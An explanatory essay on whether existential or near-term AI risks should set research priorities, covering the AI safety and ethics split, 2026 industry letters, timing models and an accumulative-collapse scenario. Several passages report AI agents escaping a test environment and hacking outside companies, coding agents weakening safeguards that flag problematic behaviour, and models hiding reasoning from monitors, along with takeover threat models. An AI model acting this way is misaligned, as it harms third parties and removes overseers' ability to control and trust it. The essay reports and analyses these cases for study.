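# Should existential risk set the priorities of AI research, or should near-term risks?

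## The dispute over AI research priorities

People who fund and carry out research on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which dangers should come first. Some choose research by how much it lowers the risk that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently cripple it. Others focus on the harm that AI systems do now or will do soon, for example when a government uses them to watch its population or when an attacker tampers with a model. Many of them regard talk of extinction as speculation that distracts from these harms. The dispute in its present form goes back about ten years.

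Setting research priorities means deciding how to divide limited money, researchers' time, computing power and policymakers' attention. Nobody makes that decision for the whole field. Governments, foundations and companies fund the research. The companies that build the largest models own much of the computing power and decide how much of it goes to safety work. Ministers and legislators choose which warnings to act on. Researchers pick their own topics, though their field narrows the choice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that a discipline's boundaries affect what its members read, who works with whom, and which experts take part in political debate.

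### The main terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition derives from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). The usual AI example is takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and then kill people or permanently keep them from power. A permanent dictatorship would also count, even if everyone survived.

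A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could still recover. Bostrom called such disasters "endurable", a category broad enough to include a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style state that lasts ten years. An AI example might be a cyberattack that cuts off power across a continent for weeks. Usage varies widely, however. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call both large-scale terrorism and harms from autonomous AI "catastrophic", without requiring that humanity recover, so an estimate of catastrophic risk means little unless the reader knows the author's threshold.

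Near-term risks come from AI systems that exist now or that people expect within a few years. AI-assisted cyberattacks are one example. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources includes them, along with misleading answers and effects on the labour market, in *International AI safety report 2026* (2026), its summary of an international expert report.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. Nobody has built it. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in late November that even the unreleased models at these two leading AI companies had not reached that level. The best-known example, Bostrom's superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, is therefore imaginary. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sets out the two premises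 behind it. The first is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a highly intelligent system need not care about people. The second is that almost any final goal gives a system reason to gather resources and stay switched on, so the paperclip maker might get rid of the humans who could turn it off.

A decisive point is a future moment, usually the arrival of superintelligence, that some people think will settle humanity's long-term fate. It might be the day a company starts up a superintelligence that nobody can later correct or stop. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, holds that an existential catastrophe must "by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh disagrees and thinks such a catastrophe could also build up from smaller harms.

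### AI safety and AI ethics

Two groups of researchers work on these risks, and relations between them have often been poor.

AI safety researchers study how to keep increasingly capable systems doing what people intend. Much of their work is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, attacking them to find weak spots, and examining their internal computations to learn how they reach their answers. Researchers in one branch, scalable oversight, look for ways to supervise models that have more knowledge than their supervisors. In a method called debate, one AI system defends an answer against challenges from another, and a human who could not have checked the answer directly judges which system won.

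AI ethics researchers, many of whom use the label "fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics" for their work, study how institutions' use of AI affects people. Their subjects include biased algorithms, misinformation, loss of privacy, the use of artists' work without consent, and the concentration of wealth and power in a few firms.

Kasirzadeh tentatively offers two explanations for the split. One is that earlier writers on existential risk imagined AI as an agent that learns by pursuing rewards in an environment, while ethics researchers studied many other kinds of system. The other is that prominent writers on existential risk often subscribe to effective altruism (the movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort) or longtermism (the view that the far future matters enormously to what we should do now), and some ethics researchers find these views irrelevant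 or objectionable. The split was evident in a 2023 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI who had just left Google to speak about existential risk. He said that his concerns differed from those of Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious".

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the boundary between the fields is a mistake. Safety researchers tend to define their field as preventing harm from AI, but in practice they treat bias or privacy as marginal because they take safety to be about catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want everyone to actually apply the broad definition and judge each project on its merits. A funder who accepted all of this would still have to rank the projects.

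### From 2016 to the *Nature* editorial

The ethics side reached a wide scientific audience through a commentary in *Nature*. In it, Crawford and Calo (2016), who had helped organise White House workshops on AI, argued that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. Hospitals and courts had adopted such systems, but there was no agreed way to measure their lasting effects on people.

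They pointed to software that judges used to estimate the risk that a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white defendants. In Chicago, the police used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that it made those people more likely to draw police attention and did not reduce crime. Another model predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well, except that it recommended sending asthma patients home. The hospital had always moved these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who needed further care, and the model treated them as low-risk.

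Crawford and Calo wanted researchers from law, sociology, philosophy and other disciplines to trace effects like these from a system's design to its regulation, and they asked governments, foundations and companies to fund much more of that work. The harms they described were well documented, but they gave no figures to show that hypothetical scenarios drew attention away from those harms. They observed only that such scenarios had dominated public debate.

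The dispute intensified in 2023. In March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development, and in May Hinton gave his warnings. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and attend to today's problems. Two weeks later, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined Hinton and hundreds of others in signing a one-sentence statement that called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that the harms people were already experiencing also needed attention.

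In that sentence, the signatories compared extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, not with biased courts or surveillance. They took no position on how to divide a budget for AI research.

*Nature*'s editors answered in June under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", calling narratives about existential risk fearmongering and unconstructive. This view also had support outside AI ethics. The same month, a group of machine-learning researchers that included Nuria Oliver and Bernhard Schölkopf made a similar plea in The Conversation, describing AI superior to humans on all tasks as even more speculative than AI that merely matches them.

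In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) made two objections to the editorial. Both men had led Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they were not neutral. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also cited a rule from safety engineering that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Their example was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 over the objections of engineers who had warned that cold would make its seals fail. They suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the human species. They argued that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly know that the risk from AI was below any such limit.

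The second objection seems to be a good reason for an institution not to dismiss existential risk, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on it. The first is weaker than it looks for anyone who manages a budget, because even someone who worries about both kinds of risk can't spend the same money on each. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time* that August, Brauner and Chan, who both worked on AI safety, argued that dealing with AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. If that is true of enough projects, much of the conflict goes away.

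### Existential risk on the agenda in late 2026

Three years later, people further inside the industry are issuing warnings and calling for stronger measures. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such risks, published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public supports it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that on June 4, 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing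 AI models.

A week later, staff at the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that using AI to automate AI research could carry progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing that progress. This is a request for a research programme from people who have some say over research. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Laura Weidinger of Google also signed; Kasirzadeh cites her work on the social harms of language models, as do Harding and Kirk-Giannini.

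The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown or mention extinction. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the letter, describes both omissions in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as deliberate choices that let more people sign. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, complained that the letter played down the danger. Some staff are blunter when they speak for themselves. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct.

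It is harder to say how many of their colleagues agree. Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask from the day of publication, with 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, those are 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of employees, or about 4% overall. Some who agreed will not have signed, and senior people signed at a much higher rate, but the count doesn't show that most employees at these companies put existential risk first.

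The Mills report of November 24 has a similar limit. It relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, who said that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, though the report doesn't give a number, no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. They disagreed about whether the control problem could be fixed. Neither company disputed the concern in its reply. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security.

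Policymakers have taken this up too. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety urged the companies to work together and said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. So senior researchers and some legislators now pay close attention to existential risk, or at least to loss of control. None of this measures how much money or computing power has gone into work on these risks.

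It also hasn't pushed present harms off the agenda inside these companies. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees of the two companies signed a separate letter against looser limits on military AI. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. This dispute is about a state's misuse of current models, and the letter drew almost as many signatures as the one on pacing.

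### What "near-term" and "long-term" mix together

The Hugging Face break-in fits badly into the two camps' vocabulary. It was a present harm to a real company, and people who fear takeover treat it as evidence for their view. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, had seen the general problem years earlier. They reviewed how researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" and found four separate questions under the two labels:

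- Capabilities: does the research concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does the effect on society come at once or much later?
- Certainty: do people understand the problem well, or is it speculative?
- Extremity: does the research take in harms of every size, or only the very large ones?

All four are matters of degree. The first two are about time. The other two are closer to motives: a preference for problems one can be sure of, and a preference for problems that could be enormous. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that the tension between these preferences is a central cause of the divide.

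Three cases show how poorly the answers match: state surveillance, AI takeover, and poisoned training data, where an attacker plants examples in a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves.

| Case | Capabilities | When the harm falls | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State surveillance | Current systems | Now, and possibly for generations | High for the practice, low for its lasting effects | From lost privacy to permanent dictatorship |
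| Poisoned training data | Current systems, and later ones that learn from the same data | When someone triggers the flaw, perhaps long after planting it | High that the method works, lower that it will do serious damage | From one wrong answer to sabotage of a vital service |
| AI takeover | Beyond current systems | Disputed: this decade, much later or never | Low | Extinction at worst |

Surveillance needs only today's technology, so it is "near-term" by the first test. But a government that used it to make itself impossible to remove would do permanent damage, and permanence separates an existential catastrophe from Bostrom's ten-year dictatorship. Takeover needs the most advanced AI of the three risks. Yet if Coxon is right about the date, takeover could happen well before anyone knows what a generation of surveillance does to a society. It would then be both existential and near-term,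 by the definition of near-term risk above. Poisoned data can't be assigned to one category in general, because the same technique could corrupt a shopping assistant or a model that helps to train its successors.

The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who in 2016 tried to rebut Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. The real disagreement was over how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

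Other disagreements are about values. Someone who believes we should help the worst-off first will probably choose work on social justice however likely an AI takeover is, but someone who gives future people equal weight may not. Some of the empirical disagreements have changed since 2020. Prunkl and Whittlestone quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2015 that he didn't worry about advanced AI for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars: nobody had set foot there, so nobody could work on the problem productively. Researchers can now study models that break out of test environments and, according to Mills's sources, conceal their reasoning from the people who monitor them. It remains open how much of what researchers learn will apply to a superintelligence.

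## Testing whether a decisive future point makes present work moot

According to the mootness argument, a decisive future point makes work on anything else, or any work done now, of little value. Suppose such a point is coming in the next decade or two, and a funder is considering a proposal to find and correct bias in the risk software that courts use. The money looks wasted either way. If superintelligence kills everyone, the corrected software will soon be useless, and if superintelligence turns out well, it can presumably fix the courts itself.

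It has at least three versions, which rest on different premises and need separate answers.

- Erasure. An event will settle humanity's long-term fate. If it goes badly, it will destroy everything that earlier work achieved. Work is worth doing only for what remains of it in the long run. So the only work worth doing is work that makes the event more likely to go well.
- Waiting. Superintelligence will arrive soon. If it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and no other problem will matter. If it is aligned, it will solve the other problems far better than people can. So people should work on alignment now and leave the rest.
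- Redundancy. AI systems will soon do research faster and more cheaply than people. They will then find within weeks whatever people could discover in the next few years. So research that people do now adds almost nothing.

Anyone who accepts the erasure or waiting argument still has a reason to fund research on existential risk. The redundancy argument doesn't exempt that research, because its premises are about who does the research rather than what it is for. If those premises hold, studying how to control superintelligence is as pointless today as studying biased courts. Anyone who uses them against near-term work has to explain why they don't also apply to existential-risk research.

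### If a catastrophe would erase earlier gains

The weak premise in the erasure version is that work counts only for what remains of it in the long run. Suppose a court's software wrongly marks a defendant as likely to reoffend, and the defendant spends 2028 in prison because of it. If someone had corrected the software in 2027, the defendant would have spent 2028 at home. Human extinction in 2035 would be a disaster for the defendant and everyone else, but the defendant would still have had that year at home. Similarly, hardly anybody thinks treating patients is a waste because they all die eventually.

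A catastrophe cancels only the benefits that would have come after it, and only if it happens. A pessimist who puts the chance of AI takeover at 60% expects, on average, 40% of the later benefits of ordinary work to survive, while an optimist who puts it at 1% expects 99% to survive. The pessimist should therefore value those later benefits about 0.4 times as highly as the optimist does, or about a tenth as highly if the pessimist's estimate rises to 90%. They differ far more on the value of preventing takeover. If both think that a given effort would remove the same share of the risk, the pessimist at 60% should value that effort 60 times as highly. The size of the risk therefore greatly affects how much to spend on preventing takeover but has little effect on whether ordinary work is worth anything.

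A defender of the erasure version can argue instead that preventing extinction matters incomparably more than fairer sentencing, because extinction would kill eight billion people and prevent the lives of everyone who might have come after them. That may well be right, but it is a different claim from erasure. It implies that work on sentencing is worth less than a project that lowers the risk of extinction, and the funder still has to find out how much the rival project lowers it.

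The comparison also assumes that once humanity has passed the decisive point, the risk of extinction falls to a very low level and stays there. Suppose instead that humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, forever. It would then survive about four more centuries on average. Removing only this century's risk would raise the average to five. One extra century is a great deal, but it is far less than the vast future that makes everything else look small. A superintelligence that reliably protected people might keep the risk low enough to secure that future, but someone who expects one dangerous technology after another isn't justified in assuming that the risk will stay low.

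### If aligned superintelligence would solve the rest

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) consider the waiting version as an objection to their own proposals. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI does so much research that many decades of technological progress arrive within a few years. They list problems this might bring, including new weapons, extreme concentrations of power and disputes over the moral status of AI systems. A sceptic could ask why anyone should prepare for these problems now when an aligned superintelligence could deal with them later.

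They think the sceptic is right about some problems. If AI will soon make drug discovery dramatically faster, putting more money into searching for drugs by hand today has limited value. The extra money matters only in the years before the AI arrives, after which the early results will be a small share of the total. They would also postpone most preparation for nanotechnology and for technology that reshapes people's preferences, though they want at least a few people to become experts in both.

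Other problems arrive before AI can help solve them. AI might disrupt how a society reasons and argues before anyone can use AI to govern that disruption. More worryingly, a small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to take complete control of a country or an AI company. Nobody else could then use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because that group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to assist willing humans who already hold some power than to seize power on its own.

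Some problems also come late but can only be addressed early. Governments are settling norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may affect how large a drone army each country builds. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Politicians and chief executives usually stay in post for years, so today's appointments and elections may determine who is in charge when superintelligence arrives.

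Their clearest example is a bargain between the United States and China. While neither country knows which of them will build superintelligence first, each may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, so both could agree in advance to share. Once one country has won, it has no incentive to sign, and its superintelligence can't bring the opportunity back. The example is idealised, because each country would have to trust the other to keep its promise. But it shows that even a very capable AI can arrive too late to help with some opportunities.

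People also have to be able to use the assistant. MacAskill and Moorhouse pointed out in 2025 that American and British civil servants who worked on sensitive subjects could not easily use the strongest models available to the public. Leaders might distrust good advice from a superintelligence, or use it only to advance their own interests. So work on who gets access to AI advisers, and on how those advisers should behave, has to start before they exist.

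MacAskill and Moorhouse write about preparing for an intelligence explosion, so they offer little directly on biased courts, but their reasoning about timing still applies. Work on a harm can wait if the harm will occur only after help arrives, or if it can be fully repaired afterwards. Wrongful imprisonment meets neither condition. Neither does surveillance that makes a government impossible to remove, and they include surveillance among the technologies that could help a regime entrench itself for an extremely long time. The best candidates for waiting are minor faults in products that something better will soon replace.

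The waiting version also assumes that aligned superintelligence is coming. OpenAI admits in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on its use of AI in its own research, that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop ever better successors. Governments might also stop or delay the technology. Someone who signs a call to prohibit superintelligence can't consistently rely on it to fix today's harms, at least while the prohibition would last.

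### If AI will soon redo today's research

Redundancy requires only AI that does research about as well as people do, not a catastrophe or a superintelligence, so it has the most evidence of any version.

In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says such a system could also do safety or alignment research, and this is the step that makes the redundancy version count against existential-risk research.

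OpenAI followed this in November with estimates of how often its agents completed tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did best at some kinds of routine work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. These rates cover only work that researchers chose to hand over. OpenAI warned that the choice of tasks may have changed since March, so some of the rise could come from people learning what agents are good at.

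Other measurements suggest the same. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. This was not a controlled experiment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,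 so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

The premise that AI will soon do a large share of research is therefore worth taking seriously. It is harder to accept that AI will discover all of "whatever people could discover". In September, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote, and over the previous six months more than half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgment, although one had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last. METR tested judgment directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*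 (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

If this pattern continues for a few years, AI will first take over research whose results a computer can check, whether it addresses existential or near-term risks. Searching for inputs that make a model misbehave is a likely early case, because a program can often tell whether an attack has worked. AI will probably take longer to take over work such as deciding what a safe system would look like or what a fair sentencing policy would be.

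Suppose that from March 2028 AI can complete any research project in a week. If a human team finishes a defence against attacks in the middle of 2027, the defence still protects people for about nine months before then, which may be enough to justify its cost. Most existential-risk research has no such interim benefit, because it is meant to help at the decisive point, and by then AI will have redone it. Taken by itself, redundancy is therefore a stronger argument against existential-risk research than against near-term research.

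Some existential-risk research still matters because people must be able to trust the AI that takes over the research. An automated alignment researcher with the wrong aims could give people a flawed method for controlling its successors, and they might not notice. This concern has some basis in practice, since OpenAI reported on October 20 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. People need ways to check and control AI researchers before handing research over to them, so they can't leave the development of those methods to the AI researchers. OpenAI is already increasing its safety work. By its own count, contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September. The company linked the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath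 of the July break-in at Hugging Face.

Slow theoretical research is harder to defend. Some researchers study the mathematics of decision-making and agency in the hope of understanding superintelligence, but their results might not be usable for decades if humans do all the work. One defence is that even unfinished theory can guide AI systems doing research. If people have stated a problem clearly and solved part of it, they can have AI finish the work and can judge the result. Otherwise they have to rely more on the AI to choose what to pursue. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue more generally that preparing good data and well-framed questions could bring AI assistance forward by a few months, which might matter enormously during an intelligence explosion.

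This defence is plausible, but only up to a point. A half-finished theory is probably better than none, but to justify the work it has to be better than whatever else the same people could have done, such as monitoring current models or working on policy. A mistaken theory could also lead many AI researchers to pursue the wrong approach. The defence is also suspiciously convenient for people who already do this kind of work. It makes a better case for spending a few months stating a problem clearly than for funding a ten-year programme. The best reason to fund the ten-year programme is still that AI progress might stall, in which case nobody else will have done the work.

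### A simple model of delay

How much value a project loses to a decisive point depends on how soon the point comes and how soon the project produces benefits. The model below illustrates this with example numbers, which are not forecasts.

A project starts to pay off after L years and from then on yields a benefit b each year. The decisive point has a constant yearly hazard h, which means that its chance of arriving in any short period, if it hasn't arrived already, is h times the length of that period in years. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after t years is then e^(−ht), and the average wait is 1/h years. Count the project's benefit only until the decisive point. The expected benefit at time t is b × e^(−ht), and adding this up from year L onwards gives:

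b × e^(−hL) / h

| Yearly hazard h | Average wait for the decisive point | Benefit if the project takes 2 years | Benefit if the project takes 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 years | 8.2b | 3.7b |
| 0.3 | 3.3 years | 1.8b | 0.17b |

If b is 100 wrongful detentions prevented each year, the two-year project prevents about 820 in total at the lower hazard and 180 at the higher one. The ten-year project prevents about 370 at the lower hazard and 17 at the higher. Tripling the hazard reduces the two-year project's value by 78% and the ten-year project's by 95%. To match the two-year project, the ten-year one would have to do 2.2 times as much good per year at the lower hazard and 11 times as much at the higher.

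A decisive point in the near future is a reason to avoid slow projects, but it doesn't make quick ones worthless. Even when the average wait for that point is little more than three years, a project that takes two years to set up still delivers nearly two years of benefit on average, and one that takes six months delivers 2.9 years.

Some people would choose a higher hazard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, who thinks Anthropic's AI research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. Automated research isn't superintelligence, but suppose someone gives even odds that the decisive point will come by March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. That implies a hazard of roughly 0.5, which makes the two-year project worth about 0.65b and the six-month project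 about 1.4b. A funder with this view should therefore still pay for good work that can start helping people next summer.

Nobody knows the right value of h, and well-informed people have recently had to revise their views. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate. A funder would do better to evaluate a project under several values of h than to settle on one.

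### Carry-over to the decisive point

The formula leaves out any effect that a project has on how the decisive point goes. Some work on present systems may have such an effect. A method for finding poisoned training data in today's models, for example, might also work on a later model that helps to train its successors. Carry-over is the extent to which work on present systems also lowers existential risk, and it adds a second term to the project's value:

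b × e^(−hL) / h + Δp × V

Here Δp is how much the project changes the chance of a good outcome, and V is how much better a good outcome would be than a bad one, in the same units as b. Correcting court software probably has a Δp close to zero. A project that addresses only existential risk has a b of zero, so its value depends entirely on the second term.

Carry-over is hard to estimate because V is enormous and Δp is a guess. Let V be a million times b, which is low if a good outcome means that humanity survives. A project that improves the chance of survival by one in a million then gains 1b, a little over half of what the two-year project produces before the decisive point at the higher hazard. If the improvement is ten in a million, the gain is 10b, which outweighs everything else. No experiment could tell these two cases apart. Setting carry-over at zero isn't justified either, since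 zero is also a guess and probably wrong for many projects. But a funder should want a specific account of how the work would affect the decisive point, and should be wary of a proposal whose whole value depends on a tiny probability that the applicants supplied. Carry-over can also be negative, for instance if a safety project makes models more useful and so speeds up the development of dangerous ones.

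If a project helps only when people finish it before the decisive point, delay shrinks its carry-over by the same factor, e^(−hL), as its near-term benefit. With a hazard of 0.3 per year, a two-year project has a 55% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project has a 5% chance. Existential-risk researchers who expect superintelligence soon therefore have the same reason as everyone else to avoid slow projects, unless their unfinished work is also useful.

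### What the model leaves out

A constant hazard is convenient but unrealistic. The hazard probably rises as AI improves, which makes the next year or two safer than the years after and strengthens the case for quick projects. It could also fall if governments agreed to slow development, and some research might help them agree. The model cannot account for a project's effect on h.

The table also leaves out any benefits after the decisive point. If things go well, a just legal system or a weapons treaty may continue to do good after that point. The table therefore understates the benefit of such work, which is often slow.

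For much technical work, obsolescence is the more serious problem. A defence that suits this year's models may be useless against attacks on next year's. If a project's yearly benefit shrinks at a rate d once the project is running, its value before the decisive point becomes b × e^(−hL) / (h + d). With d at 0.5, the two-year project is worth 1.4b at the lower hazard and 0.7b at the higher. Both values are smaller than they would be without the decay, but tripling the hazard now halves the project's value instead of removing 78% of it. A decisive point therefore takes away a smaller share of a project's value when the work would have become obsolete sooner anyway.

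The largest omission is other people's work. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015), of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied this for AI safety alone. He asked whether researchers should prepare for human-level AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years, or "later", in the 50 years after that. Most people then thought "later" much more likely, but he gave two reasons to doubt that this settled the question. The first was nearsightedness, meaning that researchers have a better idea of what will be useful against a problem that is close. The second was diminishing returns. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it grows roughly with the logarithm of the total effort, so an extra unit of work is worth half as much if everyone else does twice as much. If AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each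 person's contribution will count for more.

Cotton-Barratt collected a few estimates from colleagues and multiplied the medians. The median estimates were that AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to the soon case, and that total effort on the later case would be ten times as large. The product is 3.3, so extra work on the soon case was about three times as valuable. He then assumed the opposite about other people, that work done now attracts more work in future. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on the later case was about one and a half times as valuable.

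He thought both models were crude and that the truth lay somewhere between them. The inputs came from five to eight people who disagreed widely. The first calculation gives 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. He concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that the early scenarios might be getting too little attention.

By "soon" he meant up to 2035, and OpenAI's target is well before then. Someone who now considers the two cases equally likely, and keeps his other medians, gets 15 from the first calculation and 3 from the second, so both favour work that will be ready in time for early AI. But the medians must have changed, because far more people work on early AI risk now than in 2015, which lowers the value of each extra person.

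The same considerations apply when a funder compares existential risk with present harms. Nearsightedness favours present harms, because researchers can examine a real court or a real attack. Diminishing returns favour whichever problem has had less attention relative to its difficulty. They also limit the mootness argument, because if every funder accepted it and dropped near-term work, the easiest near-term problems would remain unsolved, and the next grant for such work would do more good than one does today.

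## Checking whether catastrophe must come at one point

The mootness argument depends on catastrophe coming at one decisive point. Kasirzadeh argues that humanity could also be lost through a long series of harms that nobody would call existential when they happen. If she is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk, even if its methods never apply to a superintelligence.

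The conventional view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that existential risk from AI comes from abrupt, large-scale events, usually caused by a superintelligence. Under her own accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until another shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She suggests that climate change works similarly, because each emission is minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

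Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events", so harm that accumulates over many events doesn't count. But his definition is not evidence about what will happen. If fifty years of decline left humanity permanently unable to recover, the loss would be just as great whether or not it met his definition.

In a sense the final shock is a decisive moment too, but it might be a fairly ordinary shock that a healthier society would have survived. Similarly, an infection can kill a patient weakened by years of illness, and a doctor who studies only the infection will miss most of the explanation.

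### How the two pathways differ

Kasirzadeh compares the pathways using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another.

| | Decisive pathway | Accumulative pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the disturbance | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each doing limited damage |
| Spread | Quickly, through almost every connected system | Through particular groups of systems, whose problems then aggravate one another |
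| Why society fails to correct it | The AI gains resources, which help it to gain more and to resist interference | Each disruption uses up some of society's capacity to deal with the next |
| Final collapse | Follows directly from what the AI does | Follows a shock that society could once have absorbed |

In one of her examples of problems aggravating one another, a government increases AI surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance. Each round weakens democratic institutions a little further, without any superintelligence.

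### The "perfect storm" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040. By then, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals have hijacked huge numbers of household devices and can use them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technologies and financial systems.

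The catastrophe then unfolds as follows:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity.
2. Financial markets, which AI trading has already made unstable, crash.
3. People protest and riot. After years of disinformation they don't trust one another, which hampers attempts to restore order.
4. Small faults in AI systems become serious under the new conditions, and hospitals and communication networks start to fail.
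5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, possibly with AI weapons.
6. The systems that civilisation depends on fail together, perhaps irreversibly.

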